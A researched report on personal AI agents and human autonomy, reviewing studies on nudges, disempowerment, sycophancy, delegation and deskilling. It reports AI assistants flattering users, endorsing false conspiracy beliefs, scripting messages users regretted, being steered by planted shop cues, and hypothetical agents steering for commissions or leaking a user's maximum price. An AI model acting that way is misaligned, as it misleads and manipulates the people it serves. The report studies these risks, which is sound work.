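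Ruth's agent might hold a note that she would pay up to $190 for a room that normally costs $140. If the hotel learned this, perhaps while negotiating with the agent, it could quote her $185. Her trust in the agent makes this more likely to work, because she has little reason to check a price she believes is already the best available. If she found out she had overpaid, the hotel could blame the agent, and the agent's operator could point out that she had approved the booking.

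The same agent could also be her best defence against surveillance pricing. The first hotel is worth only $5 more to her than the second, so if it raised its price by $45, an agent that ignored commissions would book the second. The agent could also ask for a quote without giving her name and compare it with the price she gets when signed in, which few people bother to do. Surveillance pricing is dangerous mainly when the agent shares too much about her or stops comparing offers, for instance because it always puts a partner's offer first.

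### When shops nudge the agent

Even when no commission is involved, an agent has to shop on websites designed to influence people. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (September 2026), Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues tested whether two common nudges also influence AI agents that see and click web pages as a person would.

They sent 3,600 agents to a mock online supermarket to buy food for a meal with friends. In each of six categories, such as tomatoes, milk and pasta, an agent had to choose one of two products. A third of the agents visited a neutral shop. Another third found one product in each pair already selected, and the rest saw one product described as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. In each nudged group, half of the agents were nudged towards one set of products and half towards the other, so agents that ignored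 the nudge would choose the nudged products about 50% of the time.

The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning for half of the agents and set it to high for the others. With this kind of reasoning, a model works through a problem in writing before it acts.

| What the shop did | Chose the target product, reasoning off | Chose the target product, high reasoning |
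|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Selected it in advance | 92% | 86% |
| Said it had the highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Both nudges, a preselected product and a claim about other customers, worked on all six models. When the models reasoned more, the preselection had less effect and the claim had more. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that an agent that reasons more is more likely to weigh the alternatives before accepting a preselected product. But a claim about other customers looks like information, so an agent that considers it more carefully may give it more weight.

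The averages combine very different results from individual models. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preset in 84% of choices, but high reasoning reduced that to 48%, about what chance would produce. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-mini followed the social cue 91% of the time without reasoning and 99% with it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed that cue every time in both settings. In an unplanned analysis, the smaller models were more susceptible to presets and the larger ones to the social cue.

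Halimeh and colleagues adapted the task from an earlier experiment on people and found that the nudges influenced the agents more than they had influenced the human shoppers. This counts against the idea that software chooses more dispassionately than people do. But the agents' task was unusual, because their instructions told them to pick their "preferred product" and gave no budget, diet or brand to go by. If Ruth doesn't care which tomatoes she gets, an agent that accepts the preset does her no harm, and buying what other customers liked is a sensible rule. The results show that agents follow cues when they have little else to guide them, but not that an agent would buy the more expensive tomatoes after Ruth had asked for the cheaper ones.

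To better test whether an agent protects its user, researchers could give it a user with clear wishes and a choice of two products, then nudge it towards the one that fits those wishes less well. They could measure how much the user lost and compare that with what people lose when they shop for themselves. They would also need to test newer models. At launch, Muse ran on Meta's Muse Spark and Dots on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, neither of which was among the six models tested.

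The claim that agents shield people therefore holds better for some tactics than for others. Long cancellation procedures and guilt-inducing buttons rely on people getting tired or feeling ashamed, and an agent with a clear instruction has good reason to get past them. Presets can work on an agent because it treats them as part of the task, and popularity claims can work because it treats them as evidence. A dishonest shop can make up popularity claims to mislead an agent, much as planted sources misled the assistants in *The Illusion of Choice*.

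Agents also make successful tricks easier to repeat. People differ, so a label that convinces Ruth may put her sister off. But if a label works on nearly every agent that runs on a particular model, a seller who finds it can reach all of that model's users at once. The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026) reports that advertisers are uncertain how agents will process marketing material. They can find out cheaply by testing thousands of versions on an agent of their own.

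Halimeh and colleagues propose that agents check important actions against the user's stated criteria before carrying them out. This check would catch the more expensive tomatoes if Ruth had mentioned price, but not if she had left the choice open. They also suggest that websites label presets and popularity claims so that agents can recognise and discount them. Honest shops might do this, but shops that rely on these nudges have a strong incentive not to.

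Even if Ruth ran OpenClaw and had no commissions to worry about, her agent would have to use the same shops. If she chose a small model to save money, it might accept the shops' presets more often.

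## Do users hand their judgement over to assistants?

Ruth could lose control of her choices without anyone steering her, simply by asking her agent what to think and do and following the answers. The best evidence on how often people do this comes from a chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) and found few severe cases. But the rate was much higher when people discussed their private lives, and users tended to approve of the conversations that worried the researchers.

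### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Suppose Ruth has quarrelled with her sister and asks her agent for advice. If the agent assures her, based on one curt email, that her sister is plotting against her, it distorts her beliefs. If it persuades her that people should drop relatives who upset them, although she has always put family first, it distorts her value judgement. And if she wants to make up but sends a cold message that the agent wrote, her action does not fit her values.

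This definition concerns what happens to a person in one situation, regardless of her abilities. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but owns a GPS device has lost a skill without being disempowered in this sense. A false belief is enough to meet the definition, so it covers ordinary mistakes as well as cases in which someone stops judging for herself.

### Telling potential from actual harm

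A transcript rarely shows what a user values or what she did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation could lead to one of the three distortions. They compare it to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls which drugs a patient can get and shapes what she believes about her illness, so the potential is always there. Whether it leads to harm depends on whether the doctor does what the patient considers best for herself.

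The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025, and software read them to protect users' privacy. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest, from "none" to "severe". The potential for false beliefs was mild if the chatbot let a wrong statistic pass and severe if it confirmed a delusion. For actions, it was mild if a user asked "should I send this now?" and severe if they handed over many decisions in several areas of life. When the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret.

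Sharma and colleagues compared these ratings with human ones and found that over 95% were within one level, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Moderate potential for distorted actions was about 50 times as common as severe potential, so if Opus had wrongly marked 2% of the moderate cases as severe, those errors would account for all the severe cases it reported. Opus could also have missed real severe cases, so the rates are best read as rough magnitudes.

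### How common it was

Anthropic, which makes Claude, published these rates in its own summary of the research:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The potential for distortion varied widely by subject. At least moderate potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle (9.5% in Anthropic's summary), around 5% of those on health and on society and culture, and below 1% of those on software development. Software development came up in about 40% of all conversations, which lowered the average.

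In about one conversation in 300, the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of a bereavement or an abusive relationship. Fewer users were strongly attached to Claude, depended on it to get through the day or treated it as an authority, for example by calling it "Master". The more pronounced any of these conditions was, the more often Opus found potential for distortion and signs of actual harm.

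Such signs were rare. In about 720 conversations (0.048%), or a tenth of those flagged for beliefs, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often acted on it. In about 270 (0.018%), or a fiftieth of those flagged for actions, they had apparently done something that did not fit their values. Sharma and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. But they had no comparison group, and people also regret messages they wrote without help or on a friend's advice.

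### Scripts and regrets

Users most often handed over actions by asking for a complete script. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users across 50 to 100 exchanges or more. It supplied the exact words and emojis, told users to wait three or four hours before replying, and estimated their chances. Users sent the texts with few or no changes and came straight back for the next one. Others asked for break-up messages, answers to interview questions or plans for confronting relatives.

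One summary covers about 50 cases in which users sent partners, former partners or family members messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many said they regretted it at once, with comments like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". By contrast, some users ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of a false conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, and most of them went on believing it.

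In most of these conversations, the user had asked for the verdict or the script and rarely objected to it. Anthropic therefore describes people as "voluntarily ceding" their agency while Claude obliges. The critics' argument relies on an operator with a motive to steer users, so Lanier's warning that people would defer to software unprompted fits these cases better. Users' willingness also makes the cases harder to judge. A user who is glad to be told what to do resembles Frankfurt's willing addict, and on the endorsement account she may be acting autonomously. The users who said "it wasn't me" did disown their actions, but only afterwards.

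Claude's users still had to send the messages themselves, whereas an agent can send them on the user's behalf. A study of transcripts could also miss much of what an agent does. When Ruth said in October that she wanted to spend less, the conversation would have looked harmless, and no transcript would have recorded her dismay at missing dinner with her friends.

### Why a low rate can reassure or worry

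These results can be read as reassuring, because severe potential for harm of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and the harm may not have occurred. Some flagged conversations may have helped the user. Sharma and colleagues counted it as a warning sign when Claude called a partner "abusive" and told the user to leave, but some partners are abusive, and the software had only the user's account.

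One reason for concern is scale. If people hold 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, which Sharma and colleagues consider a conservative figure, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential for false beliefs. Including moderate cases brings the share of conversations with some potential for distortion to between 0.9% and 1.9%, depending on how much the three kinds of distortion overlap. A personal agent, which reads family messages and manages appointments, may also deal with private life more often than a chatbot whose users mostly want help with code and work.

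A rate per conversation can't settle either reading, because it doesn't show how many people are affected or how often. The sample contained about 1,140 conversations with severe potential for false beliefs. They could have come from 1,140 people who each had one bad conversation, or from about 160 who had one every day that week. Someone who had one every day could be losing touch with reality, whereas a single bad conversation might have little effect. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell which was the case.

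Two of the four researchers, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, worked for Anthropic, which also supplied the data. The company has an interest in low numbers, and outsiders cannot inspect the conversations. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argued that AI could weaken people's control. The team published its rating instructions, so other operators could repeat the analysis on their own chatbots. In its summary, Anthropic also says it believes the vast majority of AI use is beneficial, but the research did not measure benefits.

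### A rise without a clear cause

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most noticeably after May 2025, but stayed below 10%.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the share climbed over several months instead of jumping when the models came out. People also began to discuss personal subjects more, but that can't be the whole explanation either, because the share rose within those subjects too. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or a different group of users may have started leaving ratings.

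Better models could produce the same trend even if nobody's behaviour changed. Suppose 100 people each rate a conversation. Forty of them do so to complain about a basic failure, and four of the other 60 conversations have potential for distortion. If a better model prevents 30 of the complaints, only 70 conversations are rated, and the share with potential for distortion rises from 4% to 5.7%. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these causes, so the trend is weak evidence that people are surrendering more of their judgement.

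### Approval and flattery

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, value judgements or actions, received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. Approval fell below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs, but it stayed above average where they had adopted false beliefs. We would expect this if people mark a conversation down only once they recognise the harm, so satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an assistant has misled someone.

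This matters to operators because they use people's preferences to train their models. They commonly train a second program, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will like, then reward the chatbot for answers that score well. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented conversations that invited a disempowering reply. Claude wrote 32 answers to each, and the ones the preference model picked were about as disempowering as the average answer. So this preference model did not push Claude towards taking over users' judgement, but it did little to prevent it.

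Flattery explains part of the approval. When Claude encouraged a false belief, it usually did so by agreeing with something the user already thought, with words like "CONFIRMED", and seldom by inventing facts. Experiments have tested how this kind of agreement, known as sycophancy, affects people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. *Science* published an extended version in 2026,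 with 2,405 participants and the same conclusions.

These experiments assigned people to chatbots at random, so they show that flattery caused the difference, which Sharma and colleagues' observations could not show. The evidence on dependence is weaker, because Cheng and colleagues measured whether people wanted to return to the chatbot but did not follow them to see whether they came to rely on it.

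Making an assistant friendlier can make it less truthful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers trained models to sound warm. The models then made errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often. They still did about as well on standard tests as before, so an operator that relied on such tests would not notice the change.

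### Testing whether assistants support agency

An assistant can leave a decision with users even when they ask to be told what to do. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models for six kinds of behaviour that they thought would support human agency. For each behaviour, they had an AI model invent thousands of user requests and kept 500 varied ones.

| Behaviour | What the invented user does | Average score |
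|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Makes a request that lacks crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false statement in a paragraph | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on its answer | 39.2% |
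| Encouraging learning | Asks for help with a problem without being told the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship, such as a romance | 33.0% |

Each response started with ten points, and another AI model, OpenAI's o3, deducted points for specific faults. A model that was supposed to help a student learn lost seven points for giving the complete answer and four for asking no guiding questions. When a statistics student wanted to work out why a measure kept falling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested a small experiment and scored ten. The older Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer and scored zero.

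No developer did best at everything. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall and were the most likely to leave important decisions to the user, averaging 59.5% against 26.1% for OpenAI's and 17.8% for xAI's. But they scored lowest on respecting unusual values, at 25.1%, while Meta's scored highest, at 56.2%. Newer models were not reliably better. Most older ones hardly ever asked a clarifying question, whereas four of the latest, including GPT-5, scored between 62% and 81% on this. But Anthropic's scores for maintaining social boundaries fell from around 90% for its Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4. All these models are now more than a year old, so the scores show how unevenly such behaviour develops but are weak evidence about Muse or Dots.

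Whether a high score is good for users is partly a matter of opinion. The 468 people who rated 900 of the responses often disagreed, with agreement of only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and o3 agreed with their average rating better than a typical rater did. The test for important decisions is especially debatable. Most models lost points for recommending a course of action after voicing some hesitation, but many good friends would do the same. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as something to maximise.

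The case for clarifying questions is stronger. When Ruth said that she wanted to spend less, her agent could have asked whether that included dinners with friends, which would have left the decision to her. But the benchmark stops after one reply, so it can't measure whether an agent asks at the right moments.

### People who feel more capable

Many heavy users would deny that they have given anything up. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants recorded videos about three notable experiences with AI. The researchers then interviewed them for about two hours in their homes or offices, and spoke to 12 of them again later. In 12 cases a friend or relative joined in, which helped reveal differences between what participants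 said they did and what others saw.

Participants most often reported that AI had made them more able to shape their lives. They said it helped them finish tasks faster, think more clearly, understand their feelings and handle other people better. A few felt better able to deal with institutions, including a father who learned enough about autism to judge the specialists treating his son. Charmaine, a woman in Singapore, credited AI with her higher pay and her colleagues' respect.

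These gains seemed to matter more to people than accuracy did. Rhonda, an American business owner, relied on a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult. Beacock and colleagues conclude that people keep using AI because it makes them feel capable, even if they don't find it reliable.

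The study reports no effect sizes, and its participants do not represent chatbot users in general. The researchers recruited people who used AI every day, so they probably missed those who had tried it, felt no benefit and stopped. Google paid for the research and employed several of the researchers. Above all, the gains are perceived, and Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some may be illusory or may weaken abilities people will need later. Many participants themselves feared becoming dependent, and few felt any more able to influence politics or the labour market.

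Both studies may be describing the same kind of user. Angela, who had recently lost a parent and drifted away from her friends, called her chatbot her adviser and "big sister". She said it had helped her reverse her prediabetes, leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Opus might well have flagged her conversations, since she was vulnerable, attached, and asking a chatbot about her relationship. Beacock and colleagues found that people with unstable lives reported the largest gains, and Sharma and colleagues found that vulnerable users' conversations had the most potential for distortion. Angela may have both needed the help and been at risk because she had few other people to ask. To judge whether the chatbot helped or misled her, we would need to know whether her manager was abusive and whether, a year later, she was glad to have left her partner.

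### How two international reports judge the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a large group of other experts and published in February, treats harm to human autonomy as a risk in its own right. Computer Weekly summarised the main concerns as weaker critical thinking and memory, and automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The report also notes that sycophantic and mistaken answers can impair people's decisions. On companion chatbots, it finds that some studies link heavy use to loneliness and emotional dependence, while others show less loneliness or no measurable effect.

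The report finds "major evidence gaps" in the research. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for people who use AI, and operators give them little access to real conversations. Hardly any studies follow the same users over time, so it is hard to tell a temporary adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change. The report calls it "highly speculative" that many individual losses of autonomy could add up to harm for a whole society.

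Five months later, a panel of 40 scientists set up by the UN General Assembly came to a similar view. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that chatbots designed for engagement can encourage overreliance and make people easier to manipulate. But it lists autonomy among the subjects on which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The evidence is "still emerging" and consists of snapshots, such as documented harms and case studies, that don't show how effects build up.

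The two reports are not independent, because Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and the panel cites the earlier report. Neither report had data on products like Muse and Dots, which came out later. Their caution still fits the studies described here. Sharma and colleagues observed one week of separate conversations, Cheng and colleagues tested brief encounters, and Beacock and colleagues relied on what people remembered and felt.

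### When deference is reasonable

A patient who takes prescribed tablets without reading the clinical trials has not given up her autonomy. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that relying on experts is often more rational than thinking for oneself, because nobody has the time or training to check everything. Sharma and colleagues likewise say that deference is not in itself harmful or a sign of disempowerment. It becomes a concern when it leads people to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions at odds with their values.

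Joseph Raz, whose conditions for an autonomous choice Danaher borrowed, offered a test for legitimate authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). An authority is legitimate if people are more likely to do what they already have reason to do by following it than by working it out themselves. Raz later added that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. He was thinking mainly of governments, but the test also suits assistants. If Ruth's agent finds better internet contracts than she does, she has good reason to follow it. But even if the agent could predict whether forgiving her sister would make her happier, she might reasonably want to make that decision herself.

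A single visit to the doctor can involve both questions of fact and questions of value. Suppose a drug would cut Ruth's risk of a stroke over ten years from 4% to 3% but would probably leave her tired. The doctor knows the figures better than she does, so she should accept them. Only she can say how much the tiredness would matter to her. If she lets the doctor decide that too, she has handed over a value judgement, though she may have a good reason, such as being too ill to think.

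Patients also have reasons to trust doctors that users of agents mostly lack. Doctors train for years, in ethics as well as medicine, and their profession expects them to respect patients' wishes. Patients can also ask another doctor for a second opinion. An agent's operator, by contrast, may earn a commission on what the agent recommends, and a second chatbot may flatter the user as much as the first. Deferring to an agent is therefore most reasonable when the user can check the results herself, as she can with a refund.

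A person who defers to an adviser has surrendered their judgement when nothing the adviser does would make them reconsider. By that standard, some of Beacock's participants kept more of their judgement than their loyalty to AI suggests. Teddy, a salesman, and Lila both kept using AI despite its failures, but only Teddy was still judging it. He accepted a small chance of error when a mistake would do little harm, and switched to another chatbot when his usual one got stuck. Lila, who doubted herself, assumed that whatever ChatGPT wrote was better than her own work and spent hours revising emails with it.

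Transcripts can't reliably show whether users still judge what their assistants produce, because "perfect, I'll send this" could come from someone who has read the message carefully or from someone who no longer reads them. Researchers could test this experimentally by asking people what matters most to them in a series of minor decisions, having their agents occasionally recommend an option that clearly conflicts with it, and counting how often the users object. If the same people objected less after six months, even though the advice had not improved, they would be handing over their judgement.

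## Does handing over tasks free people or weaken their ability to decide?

Defenders of personal agents can argue that a person who hands her chores to an agent often governs her life better than one who does everything herself, because she chooses what gets her attention. Critics reply that people lose abilities they stop using, perhaps including the ability to choose. Researchers have looked for such losses in doctors, students and essay writers, with mixed results, but they have hardly studied the ability to choose, which matters most for autonomy.

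### The argument from convenience

Each decision Ruth makes herself takes time from something else. If she spends Saturday comparing internet contracts, she keeps full control of her contract but misses an afternoon with her sister. If her agent saves her 40 minutes a day, she gains about 243 hours a year, or six working weeks, to spend on things she cares about more.

Delegating is also a choice. Gerald Dworkin, who held that autonomy requires reflecting on one's own desires, argued in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982) that extra choices have drawbacks. They take time and effort, and other people can hold the chooser responsible for the result. A person can therefore have good reasons to want fewer of them. Giving up a decision does not always reduce autonomy, and a surgeon does not govern herself less well just because she employs a secretary and a cleaner.

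This argument covers only what a person knowingly hands over. Ruth agreed to let her agent sort her mail, but she never decided to stop hearing about dinners. She also consented only once, in the autumn, and the agent still relies on that in December, when she might want something else. Convenience is therefore a strong defence of delegating tasks such as chasing a refund, where Ruth can see the result and easily cancel the arrangement. It is a weaker defence for tasks such as filtering, where she doesn't see most of what the agent does.

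### Choice engines

In *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges with Richard Thaler, argues that AI could help people choose well. A choice engine is software that helps a consumer find the option that suits her. Sunstein starts from the premise that people often lack information and make predictable mistakes, such as giving too little weight to future downsides. Both problems lead them to make choices that leave them worse off later.

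Suppose Ruth needs a refrigerator. One costs $800 and uses $95 of electricity a year, and another costs $900 and uses $60. Over 12 years, the first would cost her $1,940 and the second $1,620. Many shoppers would compare only the purchase prices. A choice engine could show Ruth the totals, list the better model first, or select it for her unless she objected, so Sunstein's proposal can be more or less paternalistic. A choice engine can also account for differences between people, which a ban on inefficient refrigerators can't. For example, if Ruth planned to move abroad in two years, the $800 model would be the better buy.

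Sunstein recognises that AI may have biases of its own, and that a badly informed or self-interested company could build an engine that exploits the mistakes it was supposed to correct. His case depends on whose interests the engine serves. An agent that gave weight to commissions when it booked Ruth's hotel could do the same when it chose her refrigerator. But an engine that served her interests would get her what she would have chosen with more time and better information, which is close to what autonomy requires.

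### Wider lives for disabled and older people

The independent living movement, which disabled activists began building in the United States in the 1960s, defined independence as control over one's own life. By this definition, someone who needs help to get dressed can be independent if she decides when she gets up and who helps her.

An agent could give some disabled people more control over their lives. A man whose tremor makes typing slow could dictate one sentence and have his agent write the full letter to the housing office. A woman who loses track of steps after a brain injury could ask for them one at a time, as often as she liked. Without an agent, such users would often do less, and they might have to wait for help from a relative who has opinions about how they should live.

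In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) list the erosion of autonomy among the risks of robots that adapt to their users, and ask when support becomes dependency. They distinguish changes that users make themselves from changes that a system makes based on what it infers about them. Changes that users make themselves are more transparent, but they take effort and disadvantage people who lack time, confidence or technical skill. The people with the most to gain from an agent may therefore also depend most on its guesses about them.

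Unnecessary help can quickly do harm. In *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients* (1982), Jerry Avorn and Ellen Langer had 72 residents practise a simple jigsaw puzzle over several sessions. The residents were already able to do the puzzle, but staff helped some of them with the pieces and only encouraged others. When the residents later worked alone, those who had received help did worse than before, while those who had received encouragement improved. The lesson for an agent is to help only with what its user can't do or doesn't want to do.

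### Tools as part of the mind

The philosopher Andy Clark would question whether relying on a tool means losing an ability. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, who has a healthy memory, recalls it. They argued that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga, so his belief about the address is partly in the notebook. Taking it away would be more like injuring him than taking his property.

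In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark applied this view to newer tools. He argued that people have always thought with the help of things outside their heads, and that fear of the result goes back at least to Plato, who has Socrates complain that writing will weaken memory. Clark also noted that human players of the board game Go began making more inventive moves after programs started to beat the best of them.

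The notebook met several conditions. Otto always had it with him, could consult it easily and trusted it without checking. He had also accepted each entry before writing it down, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this last condition was necessary. Ruth's agent may meet the other three, but it writes many of its own notes, and she never accepted its note that dinners with friends were a waste of money. Unlike a notebook, the agent is also run by a company. If the agent is part of her mind, that company can change part of her mind overnight with a software update, which makes the critics' concern more serious. Clark himself calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits that help people decide which tools to trust and when.

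### How much time people save, and what they do with it

Experiments have found that chatbots can save people a lot of time on single tasks. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks of the kind they did at work (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Those with access to ChatGPT took 40% less time, and independent graders rated their work 18% higher.

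Savings over a whole working week were much smaller. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) and found that chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. Most workers spent the time they saved on other work tasks. Both studies concern older chatbots. An agent could save more time because it also sends the email, or less if its user spends a long time checking what it sent.

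Freeing up time seems to make people happier. Ashley Whillans and colleagues, in *Buying Time Promotes Happiness* (2017), surveyed more than 6,000 people in four countries and found that those who paid others to do disliked tasks, such as cleaning, were more satisfied with their lives. Happier people might be more willing to spend money this way, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave 60 working adults in Vancouver $40 on each of two weekends, to spend on saving time one weekend and on a material purchase the other. People reported better moods and less time pressure on the day they saved time.

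The experiment was small, measured mood on single days, and covered tasks that people had chosen because they wanted to be rid of them. Whillans and colleagues suggested that paying for too much help could make people feel unable to cope and so undo the benefit. Ruth may be relieved if her agent takes over the household accounts, but if it also chooses her mother's birthday present, she gains half an hour and may lose something she enjoyed.

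### What people will and will not hand over

People say they would hand over some tasks much more readily than others. In November 2026, Signicat, a Norwegian company that sells digital identity checks, published a European survey on AI shopping. *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 65% of respondents welcomed AI help with tasks such as finding information and filling in forms, but 69% were uncomfortable with AI buying things for them. Only 19% would trust it with a small purchase and 8% with a large one. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI opening a financial product for them, 39% chose keeping final approval and 32% chose being able to override the AI at any point.

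The survey covered 4,050 adults in nine countries, all of whom had applied for a financial product in the past year, according to 商傳媒's *歐洲最新調查：近七成消費者拒絕AI代客結帳* (2026). They may therefore not be typical Europeans. Signicat also has a commercial reason to stress that people want secure ways to authorise an agent.

American surveys are less consistent. In August, the marketing agency Croud found that 69% of Americans were open to AI making purchases for them (MediaPost, *Study*, 2026). The same share of Europeans were uncomfortable with the idea. The surveys covered different countries but also asked different questions, and someone can be open to a thing in principle and still be uneasy about it today. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a survey of 2,026 American adults by SEON, which sells fraud prevention. It found that 68% used an AI agent at least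 weekly for a personal task, which is so high that many respondents probably counted chatbots. Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details even for a purchase they had requested. The share was 65% among baby boomers and 34% among millennials.

A survey for the payment company Visa, *2026 global digital shopping index agentic edition* (2026), found a similar limit on what people would delegate. In it, 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products and 51% would let it manage their loyalty programmes, but fewer than 40% would give it access to their saved payment details. In Visa's *earning consumer trust in the age of agentic commerce*, about half of respondents said they would stop using shopping agents if they could no longer see how the agents made decisions.

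People thus want to control the payment but are happy to delegate the search. Controlling the payment protects them from fraud and unwanted purchases, but it does little against steering, which happens mostly during the search. The chatbots that sold sponsored books did all their steering before participants chose a book, and every participant had the final say. The survey questions were also mostly about shopping, so the results don't show how many people would let an agent decide which friends they hear from.

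### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

The best-known evidence that abilities fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box around anything suspicious in the video. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it in only some examinations. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without AI in the three months after.

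*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After they had begun using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it.

The study did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so the two groups could have differed. For example, fewer of the later patients were women, but doctors find adenomas more often in men, so this difference should have raised the later detection rate. Zhou also questions the study because it included only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, and neither did cancer detection, though there were too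 few cancers to support a firm conclusion.

A Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (June 2026), found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

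| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland: 19 experienced | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway: 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors did not get significantly better or worse at working without AI. About as many declined as improved. Less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their detection rate without AI was also higher afterwards than before, but most of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination.

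The two results may both be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, so they may have grown used to waiting for the box. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may wear off once the software is gone. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from AI, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a modest loss. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

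A personal agent resembles the Polish situation more closely, because people keep using it. But a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues also describe, found that doctors who kept using AI maintained their unassisted detection rates, and that the best of them improved faster. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. Doctors also gain experience over three years, though, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single or limited studies and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

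### Essays, fractions and school mathematics

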